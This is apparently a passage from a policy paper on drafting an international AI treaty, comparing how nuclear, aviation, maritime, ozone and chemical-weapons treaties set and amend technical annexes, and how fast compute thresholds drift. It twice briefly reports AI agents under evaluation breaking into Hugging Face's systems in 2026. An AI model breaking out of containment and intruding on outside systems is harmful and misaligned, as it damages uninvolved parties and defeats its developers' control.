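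The subsidiary arrangements sit below the agreement and specify how its procedures apply in practice. The state and the agency can change them without amending the agreement. The general part covers matters common to the whole country, such as the format of reports, and IAEA's *Other Documents* lists model versions from 2017. A facility attachment, at the lowest level, covers a single plant. For example, the European Commission (1979) reported that the rules for coordinating European and IAEA inspectors would move from Britain's general arrangements to the attachments for individual plants.

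The rules on reporting missing nuclear material are spread across every layer. Under Article III, the purpose of safeguards is to prevent the diversion of nuclear energy to weapons. The model agreement requires the state to report without delay if it believes it may have lost more than a specified amount. The subsidiary arrangements set that amount, and the facility attachment gives the limit for a particular plant. In the United States, the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) list these loss limits among the contents of an attachment, and the commission amends operators' licences to put safeguards requirements into effect. Officials and engineers can therefore set the number of grams without reopening the purpose that all the parties negotiated.

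The upper layers also set deadlines for the lower ones. Under Article III, a state that joined at the start had 180 days to begin negotiating its agreement, which had to enter into force within 18 months after that. The model text sets a target of another 90 days for subsidiary arrangements. Many states missed the treaty's deadlines, some by decades, but the dates made the delays visible. An AI treaty that leaves its annexes for later would need similar deadlines.

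Moving a rule to a lower-level document does not always make it less contentious. The model agreement leaves the deadline for giving the IAEA design information about a new plant to the subsidiary arrangements. The usual deadline was once 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In the early 1990s, after Iraq's secret weapons programme was discovered, the Board asked states to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted this in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was returning to the old rule. The agency replied that a state could not change the arrangement alone. In 2009 Iran disclosed an enrichment plant under construction at Fordow, and whether it had broken its obligations by not reporting the plant earlier depended largely on a deadline set two layers below the treaty. Iran argued that its parliament had never ratified the change. An AI agency would face the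 same argument if it put a politically sensitive duty, such as advance notice of a new data centre, in a document that legislatures had not approved.

A number outside the treaty can also go out of date. Under the model agreement, safeguards aim to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time, but the agreement gives no figure. The IAEA sets the figures itself, using eight kilograms for plutonium. Critics have argued since the 1990s that a competent bomb-maker needs far less. The agency could lower the figure without amending the treaty, but it has not done so, partly because a lower figure would mean more inspections.

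### Applying the test to AI

Purpose-based wording like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention would cover some AI risks well. A ban on developing AI to attack hospitals or power grids could apply whatever model the attacker used. But many fears about frontier AI concern accidents. OpenAI was testing its agents when they broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Testing is a peaceful purpose, so OpenAI would not have violated a rule based only on the developer's intentions.

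The main text would therefore need a ban framed by risk as well. It might forbid any party to develop, or allow anyone to develop, a system that could cause mass casualties or escape human control, unless the developer has shown that its safeguards are adequate. Such wording could last for decades, but someone has to decide which systems it covers, and the methods for deciding are immature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, cites a statement by the UK's AI Security Institute that its tests cannot currently certify a system as safe.

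One solution is a legal presumption that connects the broad rule to something measurable. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the If Anyone Builds It campaign to stop the development of superintelligence, defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. That definition will go out of date slowly, but nobody could safely test whether a system meets it. The draft therefore presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its numerical limits is aimed at superintelligence. The drafters call those limits guesses and keep them in the treaty text only for clarity. They suggest that a real treaty might leave such details to separate agreements, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did.

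The draft's definition of AI also has to last. If Anyone Builds It warns that a treaty banning only machine learning might encourage researchers to look for methods it doesn't cover. For this reason, the drafters accept a definition that is "possibly too broad", though they would refine it to exclude spellcheckers and other obviously safe software. A main text can be that broad if annexes direct inspectors to a much smaller set of activities, as the chemical schedules do.

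The European Union's AI Act already uses a presumption. It places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which must, among other things, test the models, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The definition covers models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. Since that is hard to judge, Article 51 presumes it for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold, but training it on twice as much text would put it above.

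The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria in an annex to the Act that include the model's number of users. Evidence can therefore override the threshold in either direction, which limits the damage if the threshold is wrong.

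The 10²⁵ figure is in an article of the Act, yet the Commission can change it through a delegated act. The Commission adopts such an act itself, and it takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months. The Act requires the Commission to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Whether a number is in the main text or an annex evidently matters less than the procedure for changing it. But the Commission answers to an elected parliament and a court, and EU member states have delegated powers to it for decades. The United States and China would probably not trust a new treaty body as much.

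The table applies the test to some likely provisions of an AI treaty. The lifetimes are rough judgements.

| Provision | Bargain or measure? | Useful life | Would states refuse over it? | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on systems above an agreed level of risk | Bargain | Decades | Yes | Main text |
| Duty to declare large training runs and admit inspectors | Bargain | Decades | Yes | Main text |
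| Exemptions, for example for military systems | Bargain | Decades | Yes | Main text |
| Procedure for changing annexes | Bargain | Decades | Yes | Main text |
| Compute threshold | Measure, but it determines who is covered | One to four years | If it moved far enough | Annex, within limits in the main text |
| Method of counting FLOP | Measure | A few years | Rarely | Annex |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Measure | Months | Rarely | Technical guidance below the annex |
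| Access arrangements at one data centre | Measure | Until the site changes | No | Agreement between the state and the agency |

The counting method needs more care than its place in the table suggests. Scholefield and colleagues report disagreement about whether to count only the computation used in a model's initial training, or also the computation used to refine and run it. If developers move more of their computing to stages the rule leaves out, a model can become more capable while its official total stays the same.

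### How fast a compute threshold drifts

The table gives a compute threshold a short life because algorithms keep improving. Suppose that a certain capability takes C₀ operations to train today, and that better methods divide the requirement by a factor g every year. After t years the same capability takes C₀ / gᵗ operations. The time it takes the requirement to fall to a lower amount, C₁, is:

t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln(g)

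If the capability takes 10²⁴ FLOP today, it will take 10²² after ln(100) / ln(g) years. The table gives results for three values of g. The last column assumes that the threshold stays at 10²⁴ FLOP, and shows how much compute a developer would have needed at the start to match what they could achieve just under that threshold three years later.

| Yearly improvement, g | Years for 10²⁴ to fall to 10²² | Effect of a 10²⁴ run after three years |
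|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 2.6 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 16 | 1.7 | 4.1 × 10²⁷ |

The value of g is uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues analysed more than 200 language-model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which makes g roughly 2.8. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, so g could be as high as 5.3 or as low as 1.8. A hundredfold fall in the compute needed would then take between 2.8 and 7.8 years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that g had risen to about 4.

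Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which is only a loose guide to abilities such as hacking. A single value of g may also be too simple. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain to improvements that help large models more than small ones, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models. If so, small training runs have gained efficiency more slowly than the average suggests. A value of 16 is well above the range Ho and colleagues found, but their data end in 2023, so a cautious drafter should check that the treaty would still work at that value.

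Even a fast amendment procedure cannot fully keep up with this drift. The change to the chemical schedules took just over six months from decision to effect. In six months, a compute threshold would weaken by a factor of 1.7 if g is 3, or 4 if g is 16. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, say that thresholds may need revision as often as every couple of months. A treaty body that meets once a year could not keep to that schedule, but it could set the threshold low enough to allow for a year of drift.

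Lowering the threshold works only while dangerous training runs remain large. The If Anyone Builds It draft would not monitor clusters of up to 16 H100s, which are powerful Nvidia chips. At a realistic 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 of these chips would take about five years to complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days for one of 10²². Once a dangerous capability takes so little compute, a lower number in the annex will not help unless inspectors can also find very small clusters. Otherwise, the parties would have to control something else, such as research into better methods or the use of finished models, which would mean renegotiating the main bargain.

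The main text also has to say what the threshold is for, so that it is clear which direction it should move. If the aim is to catch a fixed level of danger, better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The EU's definition instead compares each model with the most advanced ones. As those grow, a fixed threshold covers more models that are no longer near the front, which is a reason to raise it. If the treaty did not state the purpose, two governments could in good faith demand opposite changes based on the same evidence.

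### When the annex carries the whole bargain

Drafters who worry about obsolescence may push too much into the annexes. An article that obliged parties to "prevent unacceptable risks from AI, as defined in Annex A" would never go out of date, but a government that ratified it would not know what it had accepted. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed run from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. A threshold of 10²⁵ would apply mainly to a small group of well-funded developers, while 10²¹ would reach universities and small firms in many countries. If the annex could set either number, whoever controlled the annex would decide which developers the treaty covered.

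The Kyoto Protocol ran into this problem with forests. In 1997 industrialised countries accepted binding targets before they had agreed how much credit each would get for the carbon its forests absorbed. Generous credits could replace a good part of the required cuts, and talks in The Hague broke down over the issue in November 2000. A year later, in Marrakesh, Russia got its yearly limit on credits for forest management raised from about 17 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon. The other parties had little choice, because the United States had pulled out and the protocol needed Russia to ratify. The rule for measuring the bargain had become part of it, and leaving that rule open had allowed Russia to demand better terms.

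An AI treaty can reduce this danger by limiting what an annex may do. The chemical schedules come with criteria that parties must take into account before they add anything. INFCIRC/153 uses a different kind of limit. It lets a state ask to exempt small amounts of nuclear material, such as up to ten tonnes of natural uranium. The Board may raise the amounts written in the agreement but not lower them, so a state knows when it signs the minimum it will be able to exempt.

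Fixed upper and lower bounds on a compute threshold would also go out of date if they were set in the main text. If the annex could move the threshold only between 10²⁴ and 10²² FLOP, reductions would reach the lower bound in about four years with g at 3, and in under two with g at 16. A limit on the rate of change would last longer. The main text could let the treaty body lower the threshold by up to a factor of ten each year, on published evidence that the compute needed for a specified danger had fallen. Each legislature would then know the largest annual reduction it was approving. This limit would be high enough with g at 3 or 6. With g at 16 it would be too low, and the parties would have to decide together whether to lower the threshold faster.

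## Letting a council adopt technical standards: the aviation annexes

Once drafters move a rule out of a treaty's main text, they must decide who may write and change it. The Chicago Convention gives this power to an elected council of states within the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). It also lets a state depart from most standards, as long as it tells the other states. Under this arrangement, ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures across 19 annexes and six sets of procedures.

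### The five articles behind the annexes

The system rests on five articles of the United Nations' *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1948). Under Article 37, each state undertakes to collaborate in securing "the highest practicable degree of uniformity" in its aviation rules. The same article requires ICAO to adopt standards on eleven listed subjects, from airworthiness to log books, and on other safety matters as they arise. States therefore promise to work towards common rules, but they don't promise to obey every one.

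Under Article 54(l), the Council, ICAO's governing body, must adopt the standards and, "for convenience", call them annexes. Lawyers generally take that phrase to mean that the annexes are not part of the treaty. When Panama signed the treaty, it recorded its understanding that the annexes were "recommendations only, and not binding obligations".

Under Article 90, two-thirds of the Council must vote for an annex or an amendment to one. The Council then sends the text to every member state, and it takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of the states object first. ICAO has 193 members, so 97 would have to object. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, no majority has done so in more than 70 years.

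Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or thinks it needs a different rule. The state must notify ICAO at once, and the Council must tell all the other states, but nobody has to approve the departure. For example, the United States gives altimeter settings in inches of mercury, while the ICAO unit is the hectopascal. If a crew hears "992" and sets 29.92 inches instead of 992 hectopascals, the aircraft will fly about 600 feet lower than its altimeter shows. The duty to notify matters because a crew that knows about the difference can guard against this mistake.

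Under Article 12, the international rules on flight and manoeuvre apply directly over the high seas, and states cannot notify a difference. In its own airspace, a state must keep its rules as close as possible to the international ones. For example, when two aircraft approach head-on, each must turn right. If one state told its pilots to turn left, a warning to the other states would be little help to a crew with seconds to react. Article 12 covers only civil aircraft. For military, customs and police aircraft, governments promise only to have "due regard" for the safety of others.

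The annexes contain standards and recommended practices (SARPs). ICAO uses a standard where it considers uniform application necessary for safety or efficiency, and a recommended practice where it considers uniformity desirable. *Making SARPs*, a guide from the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations, explains that states should try to follow recommended practices but need not. Annex 14, on airports, uses both for the clear area beyond a runway, which limits the damage when an aircraft overruns. For larger runways, the standard is at least 90 metres and the recommended practice is 240. An airport with 100 metres meets the standard, so its government has no difference to report under Article 38.

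### Who sits on the Council

The Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, elects the Council every three years. Article 50 requires the Assembly to give adequate representation to the states of chief importance in air transport, those that contribute most to navigation facilities, and states whose election ensures that every major region has a seat. The Council decides most matters by a simple majority, and no state has a veto.

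The Council began with 21 members, and amendments of 1961, 1971, 1974 and 1990 raised the number to 36, according to the Government of Indonesia's *Perpres Nomor 46 Tahun 2018* (2018). In October 2016, states signed two more amendments, which added four seats to the Council and two to its technical commission. Each needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO received the last ones from Ecuador on 12 June 2026. The Assembly filled the new Council seats on 20 November, electing Ethiopia, Türkiye, Oman and Indonesia, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*. Adding the seats took almost ten years because their number is set in the treaty's main text, whereas the Council could amend the annexes throughout that time without any ratifications.

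The Air Navigation Commission does most of the technical work. States nominate its members and the Council appoints them, but they are supposed to act as independent experts. The Commission has recommended the standards in 17 of the 19 annexes, according to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission*.

A separate expert body can be useful because a government that has lost its vote on the standards can still nominate an expert to help write them, as Russia did. The Assembly voted Russia off the Council in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Russia did not stand for the new seats in November 2026, which Ukraine's infrastructure ministry attributed to pressure from Ukraine, the United States and European governments, Interfax-Ukraine reported. On 1 October 2026 the Commission still had a member whom Russia had nominated, alongside members from the United States and China.

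### From proposal to application

Ideas for new standards come from accident investigators, states, regional bodies and industry, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, an article from ICAO's magazine. IFATCA describes the next steps. The Commission approves a "job card" setting out the problem, the work needed and a timetable. For a complex subject, a panel of specialists then drafts the text. The Commission checks the draft for controversial points and sends it to states and international organisations, which normally have three months to comment. It then settles the wording and passes the text to the Council.

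After the vote, an amendment becomes part of the annex on its effective date, unless a majority of states have objected, and states should follow it from its applicability date. The table compares ICAO's usual timetable with the one in *Adoption of Amendment 54 to Annex 11* (2025), an ICAO letter to member states about the annex on air traffic services.

| Step | Usual timing | Amendment 54 |
|---|---|---|
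| Council adopts the amendment | March | 2 April 2025 |
| Deadline for disapproval, and effective date | About four months after adoption | 4 August 2025 |
| Deadline for notifying differences | One month before application | 27 October 2025 |
| States apply the amendment | November | 27 November 2025 |

Under Article 38, states have 60 days from adoption to notify differences from an amended standard. In its letter, ICAO gave them almost seven months. Governments need that time to change their own regulations, and many cannot know within 60 days whether they will manage it.

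ICAO says a standard typically takes about two years to go from first proposal to adoption. States then have another eight months before they apply it. Drafting and consultation take up most of the total time, since the Convention requires only a Council vote and three months for objections.

Standards that need new equipment can take far longer. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, the Council adopted a standard in March 2016 requiring new large airliners to transmit their position automatically at least once a minute when in distress. It set a starting date of January 2021 and later moved it to January 2025. The United States' *Optimizing Development of ICAO Standards and Associated Procedures for Effective Implementation*, a 2022 paper for the ICAO Assembly, gives this as an example of a date that was unachievable worldwide from the outset. When the Council adopted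 the standard, manufacturers still had to design the equipment, regulators had to write rules for it, and rescue services needed a shared database of aircraft positions.

### Why states conform when they may depart

Article 33 gives states a strong practical reason to meet the standards. Each state must recognise the airworthiness certificates and crew licences that other states issue, provided the requirements for them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. Without this rule, an airline would have to satisfy a different regulator in every country it served.

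Suppose a state licenses airline pilots after less training than the standard requires. It can comply with Article 38 by notifying ICAO of the difference. But under Article 39 it must write the shortfall on each pilot's licence, and under Article 40 those pilots may fly abroad only with the permission of each state they enter. The state's airlines could therefore lose most of their international business.

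This pressure is much weaker for standards that don't involve certificates or licences. Under Article 28, a state must follow the standards for airports, weather services and radio facilities only "so far as it may find practicable". ICAO's audits and large markets' bans on unsafe foreign airlines add some pressure there.

The 1919 Paris Convention on air navigation, which the Chicago Convention replaced, was stricter. Its annexes had the same legal force as the treaty. An international commission could amend most of them by three-quarters of all possible votes, including those of at least three of five named powers: the United States, the British Empire, France, Italy and Japan. An amendment bound every party as soon as the commission had notified them all, and parties had no general right to depart from it by giving notice.

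The United States signed the Paris Convention but never ratified it, and neither Germany nor the Soviet Union joined. The evidence doesn't show that binding annexes kept them out, or that the right to depart from the annexes explains Chicago's near-universal membership. The Paris treaty also placed its commission under the League of Nations, which the US Senate had refused to join, and by 1944 far more governments needed international air routes. The comparison does show that a flexible system can still produce a high degree of uniformity when states want access to one another's airspace.

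### Differences that nobody reports

The system depends on states reporting their differences, and many do so poorly. In a draft resolution attached to its 2022 paper, the United States said that many members have difficulty meeting their obligations under Articles 37 and 38 and keeping up with frequent amendments. It also mentioned a rise in notified differences, which could mean that more states are departing from the standards or only that more are reporting their departures.

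Neither statement gives a figure for unreported differences. These are hard to count because a state that files nothing may comply fully, or it may never have compared its regulations with the annex. Checking all 193 states against more than 12,000 provisions would take over 2.3 million comparisons. ICAO has tried to reduce this uncertainty by asking states to report compliance as well as differences, as it did for Amendment 54.

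Only a few countries host frontier developers, so this would be easier to manage in an AI treaty than in aviation. The treaty could require each of these countries to respond to every new standard by either declaring that it complies or stating exactly how it differs. Failing to respond would then itself be a breach.

### Which AI rules could allow departures

Aviation suggests a workable test for AI. A right to depart from a standard is tolerable if other states can protect themselves once they know about the difference, and dangerous otherwise.

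The treaty could easily tolerate departures from a common format for incident reports. If Japan used different categories from Canada, the treaty's secretariat could convert them, though this would take some time. The treaty could also tolerate most differences in testing methods. If one government used its own test for hacking ability, others could read the results with caution or repeat the work with their preferred test. They would need to know exactly what that government had done, so the duty to describe the method should allow no exceptions.

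Rules against the theft of models fail the test. A dangerous model stolen from a poorly guarded data centre can cause harm anywhere, and public notice would make theft easier by revealing which country had the weakest protection. Rules on containment during evaluations also fail. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 harmed a company that had no part in the evaluation, and a warning that OpenAI's containment was below standard would not have stopped them. A compute threshold fails too, because a state that notified a much higher threshold could attract the developers whom the treaty was meant to restrain.

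Article 12 is the obvious precedent for these rules, but it required less of states than an AI rule would. No state owns the airspace over the high seas, so governments gave up little control at home when they accepted common rules there. An AI rule that states had no right to depart from would apply to data centres on their own territory, including some with military uses. The Chicago Convention excluded military aircraft even over the high seas.

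The 1944 rule on pilotless aircraft may be a closer match for AI agents that act abroad. Under Article 8, no such aircraft may fly over another state's territory without that state's special authorisation. A similar AI rule could require a state's permission before anyone tests an agent on computers in its territory. This would protect the state at risk without regulating how other states run their own laboratories. However, an intruding agent would be much harder for a government to detect than an aircraft.

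### How far the comparison with aviation holds

Aviation standards mostly describe practice that engineers and pilots already trust. The US draft resolution calls for them to be "broad, mature and stable", and AI safety testing is not yet any of these. At ICAO's 2025 Assembly, some states argued that a regulatory framework for AI in aviation would be premature, and the Assembly's Executive Committee urged caution about being "overly prescriptive", according to *Outcomes of 42nd Session of Assembly*.

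A council could adopt some standards while methods are still immature. For example, it could already require developers to let an outside evaluator test a model before release, and leave the choice of tests to guidance. ICAO similarly keeps detailed specifications in separate documents. The United States suggested that ICAO issue some new rules as recommended practices first and turn them into standards after more study. An AI council could likewise recommend a test first, and make it compulsory only after laboratories in several countries had run it on the same model and got similar results.

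Slow revision is a more serious problem. A compute threshold that took two years and eight months to revise would weaken about 19-fold in that time if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and nearly 120-fold if they became six times as efficient. An AI council would need full-time technical staff and a shorter consultation. It should also not copy Article 41, which exempts an aircraft type from a new airworthiness standard if its maker submits the prototype for certification within three years of the standard's adoption. The same three-year window would exempt several generations of AI models.

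States would probably depart from AI standards for different reasons, too. Many states that miss aviation standards lack money or trained staff, and their own airlines and passengers bear much of the risk. A government hosting a frontier developer would more likely depart to gain an advantage, while other countries shared the danger. Mutual recognition like that in Article 33 could weaken that incentive for models sold abroad, because a developer would rather pass one accepted evaluation than a separate one in each market. But a company that uses a model only for its own research, or sells it only to its own country's military, does not need foreign recognition.

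The right to depart also helps to explain why states accept majority voting in the ICAO Council. With 40 members, 27 votes can adopt a standard for all 193 states, and the United States and China could both be outvoted. They can accept this because, outside the high seas, an outvoted state can still notify a difference. If an AI council adopted rules on model security or compute with no right to depart, the two governments would almost certainly demand permanent seats and a veto, which would let either of them block such rules.

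## Changing binding rules without a new ratification

The Chicago Convention's standards can change without ratification partly because a state that dislikes one can usually give notice that its own rules differ. A compute threshold for AI could not work like that, so the treaty's drafters need a procedure for changing it for every party at once. The treaties on merchant ships, ozone and chemical weapons have procedures close to this, and they differ in how they treat a state that objects.

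### Ships: silence counts as consent

The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) regulates the construction, equipment and operation of merchant ships. Under the 1960 version, an amendment took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted it. The UN's maritime agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, on matters such as fire safety and the carriage of grain. None entered into force, mostly because governments were slow to send in their acceptances and many never did. The number of acceptances needed also kept rising as more states joined.

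A conference in London in late 1974 wrote a new convention that treated a party's silence on an amendment as acceptance rather than refusal. Under Article VIII, reproduced in i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, a proposed amendment must circulate for at least six months before the IMO's Maritime Safety Committee considers it. All parties to the convention may take part in the committee for this purpose. Two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the amendment, as long as at least a third of all parties are present.

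Governments then have two years to object, counted from the day they receive the text. The committee can vote by a two-thirds majority to shorten this period to as little as one year. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it counts as accepted (tacit acceptance) and takes effect six months later.

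The delay is therefore 30 months by default and 18 months at the shortest. The amendments that the committee adopted on 20 May 2004 took effect on 1 July 2006, a little over 25 months later. A list from the Hong Kong Marine Department shows that the amendments of 2010 to 2012 generally took 19 or 20 months, so the committee now keeps the delay close to the minimum.

A state that objects does not have to apply the amendment, but other parties may then stop recognising its ships' certificates on the matter the amendment covers. A state that only needs more time can exempt itself for up to a year, and the others must keep recognising its certificates during that time.

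Tacit acceptance does not apply to the articles of SOLAS or to the first chapter of its annex, which contains the general rules on surveys and certificates. Changes to these still need acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and they bind only the states that accept them. The 1974 convention also had to be ratified, and it entered into force only in May 1980. An AI treaty would face the same initial wait, even with a quick procedure for changing its annexes.

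### Ozone: adjustments that bind the states that voted no

The Montreal Protocol goes further than SOLAS because a party cannot opt out of an adjustment. Under Article 2(9), in the text published by Japan's industry ministry (METI), parties can adjust the size and timing of the cuts in production and consumption. They can also adjust each listed chemical's ozone-depleting potential, a factor that converts tonnes of different gases into a common measure of harm.

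The secretariat must send out any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they may adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. In the 1987 text, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the largest consumers a good chance of blocking a change.

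A 1990 amendment, published by UNEP, replaced the consumption test with a double majority. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries to which Article 5 gives more time to comply, and a majority of all other parties. Suppose that 110 of these developing countries and 40 other parties vote. The developing countries could reach two-thirds, or 100 votes, by themselves, but they would also need 21 of the other 40. Industrialised countries likewise cannot impose an adjustment on the developing ones.

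An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol binds all parties under Article 2(9)(d), which the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* quotes. It takes effect six months after the UN, as depositary, circulates the decision, unless the decision says otherwise. The paperwork adds a little time. Parties adopted adjustments in London on 29 June 1990 that took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows a similar gap of about eight months, from 7 December 1995 to 5 August 1996.

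The parties have used adjustments to make large changes. The 1987 protocol required industrialised countries to halve their consumption of CFCs. The London adjustments replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and a further adjustment in 1992 moved the date forward to 1996. A government that had ratified a 50 per cent cut therefore had to end consumption altogether, although its parliament had never voted on the change.

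The power covers only substances already on the protocol's lists, and adding a new one requires a formal amendment. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are strong greenhouse gases. HFCs were not listed, so the parties adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016 to add them. It needed 20 ratifications and entered into force on 1 January 2019, but only for states that had ratified it. The United States ratified it in 2022.

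According to the text from the Government of Canada, the Kigali Amendment also widened Article 2(9) so that parties can adjust the global warming potentials of the listed gases, which compare their effects on the climate. States had to ratify the treaty's extension to a new problem, but they can revise these figures without ratifying again.

An AI treaty designed this way could lower its threshold for training compute by adjustment, but it would need an amendment to cover the computing power used to run finished models. Drafters who expect developers to shift computing power from training models to running them should cover both from the start, even if they set the first threshold for running models so high that it affects nobody.

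### Chemicals: an objection sends the decision to all the parties

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes ordinary amendments very hard to pass. A third of the parties must support holding an amendment conference, where a majority of all parties must vote in favour, with none against. Every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment.

The same article contains a simplified procedure for changing the annexes. It covers all changes to the three schedules of chemicals, and changes to the other annexes if they concern only administrative or technical matters. Any party may propose a change. The director-general has 60 days to evaluate the proposal, and the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends adoption and no party objects within the next 90 days, the change is approved. It binds all parties 180 days after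 the director-general notifies them, unless the Council recommends or the full Conference sets a different period.

If any party objects, the Conference of all parties makes the decision at its next session. It tries for consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority. An objecting state can therefore delay the decision and have it debated more widely, but it cannot veto the decision or exempt itself from it.

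This procedure cannot change some parts of the annexes. These include the rules and definitions for challenge inspections, which one party can demand in another's territory at short notice. They also include the general principles for handling confidential information and the measures that protect secrets at inspected sites. The drafters gave these parts the same protection as the main text, presumably because governments had accepted intrusive inspections only with these limits.

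The procedure was first used to change the schedules when the Novichok nerve agents were added. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, describes what happened. Several states called for action in April 2018, a month after the attack in Salisbury, and Russia itself suggested that the OPCW's staff draft a change. But the procedure could begin only with a formal proposal from a party, and the United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted one on 16 October.

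The OPCW then used nearly all the time it had. The director-general's evaluation took 59 days, and the Council recommended adoption on 14 January 2019, 90 days after the proposal. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. It had meanwhile proposed five additions of its own as a package, which the Council rejected in February, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of the five did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

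On 9 April, five days before the deadline, Russia objected to the Western proposal and Burundi objected to the rejection of the Russian one. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference, and Russia revised its list over the following months. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted the two proposals together by consensus. OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), the decision on the Western proposal, added two families of chemicals.

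Without the objections, the Western proposal could have taken effect in October 2019. One state's opposition delayed it by about eight months, to June 2020.

Even the updated list was soon incomplete. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, Kelle reports, the laboratories found a nerve agent that was on no schedule, although it combined features of several newly listed ones. The convention's purpose-based ban still covered it.

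### What each delay would cost a compute threshold

The table compares the delays that the treaty texts set between the adoption of a change and its legal effect. The last column shows how much a fixed compute threshold would weaken during each delay, assuming that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year.

| Procedure | Who adopts the change | What a dissenting state can do | Time from adoption to effect | Weakening |
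|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal adjustment | The parties, by consensus or a double majority | Nothing after the vote | 6 months, unless the decision says otherwise | 2.4 times |
| Chemical schedules, after an objection | The Conference, by consensus or two-thirds | Nothing after the vote | 180 days, unless the Conference decides otherwise | 2.4 times |
| Chemical schedules, no objection | The Executive Council recommends and parties stay silent | Send the decision to the Conference | 270 days: 90 for objections, then normally 180 | 3.8 times |
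| SOLAS annex, shortest period | Two-thirds of the committee | Opt out, or help to block | 18 months | 15 times |
| SOLAS annex, default period | Two-thirds of the committee | Opt out, or help to block | 30 months | 88 times |
| Kigali Amendment | The parties, followed by 20 ratifications | Decline to ratify | 26 months, for the first states to ratify | 53 times |

Only SOLAS sets a firm minimum for the whole delay. The chemical procedure fixes the 90 days for objections, but the Council or the Conference can change the 180 days that follow. The Montreal parties can choose any date, so in theory they could bring an adjustment into force within days. Adding the two months of paperwork in 1990 and 1995 would raise the weakening for an adjustment from 2.4 times to about 3.3. With aviation's legal minimum of three months, it would be 1.6 times.

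These figures all exclude negotiating time. A Montreal proposal needs six months' notice before the meeting, so it usually takes at least a year to go from proposal to effect, in which time the threshold would weaken sixfold. A SOLAS amendment takes at least two years, in which the threshold would weaken 36-fold. The Novichok change took 600 days from formal proposal to legal effect, long enough for the threshold to weaken 19-fold, and the proposal came seven months after the attack.

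Some of the delay in shipping gives shipyards and equipment makers time to redesign and install equipment. AI developers would not need that time, because a lower threshold may require them to file a declaration or apply for a licence, and they could do either in weeks. If a change took effect after 30 days, a threshold would weaken by only about 16 per cent in the meantime.

Developers would still need protection from rules that change during a training run. SOLAS, the maritime safety convention, normally applies new structural requirements only to ships whose construction starts on or after the date the requirements take effect. If an AI treaty did the same, developers would have an incentive to start large runs just before that date, so a lower threshold should apply to every run that begins after the proposal to lower it is published.

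### Rules that no legislature approved

All of these procedures can bind a state to a rule it never approved. SOLAS treats a government's silence as acceptance, but a small ministry may have been silent because it had nobody free to study the amendment. Under the Montreal Protocol, a government that votes against a change and loses must still comply, even though its legislature, which approved the original treaty, has no vote on the change. This lack of consent would be a stronger objection to AI rules than to rules on refrigerants, because AI rules would restrict an industry that some governments regard as central to their economic and military strength.

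An American court dealt with part of this problem in a 2006 case about methyl bromide, a soil pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the Montreal parties had used an adjustment to make industrialised countries stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties would agree later. In March 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses in 2005, of which up to 7,659 tonnes could come from new production and the rest was to come from existing stocks. They also decided that each country should take its available stocks into account.

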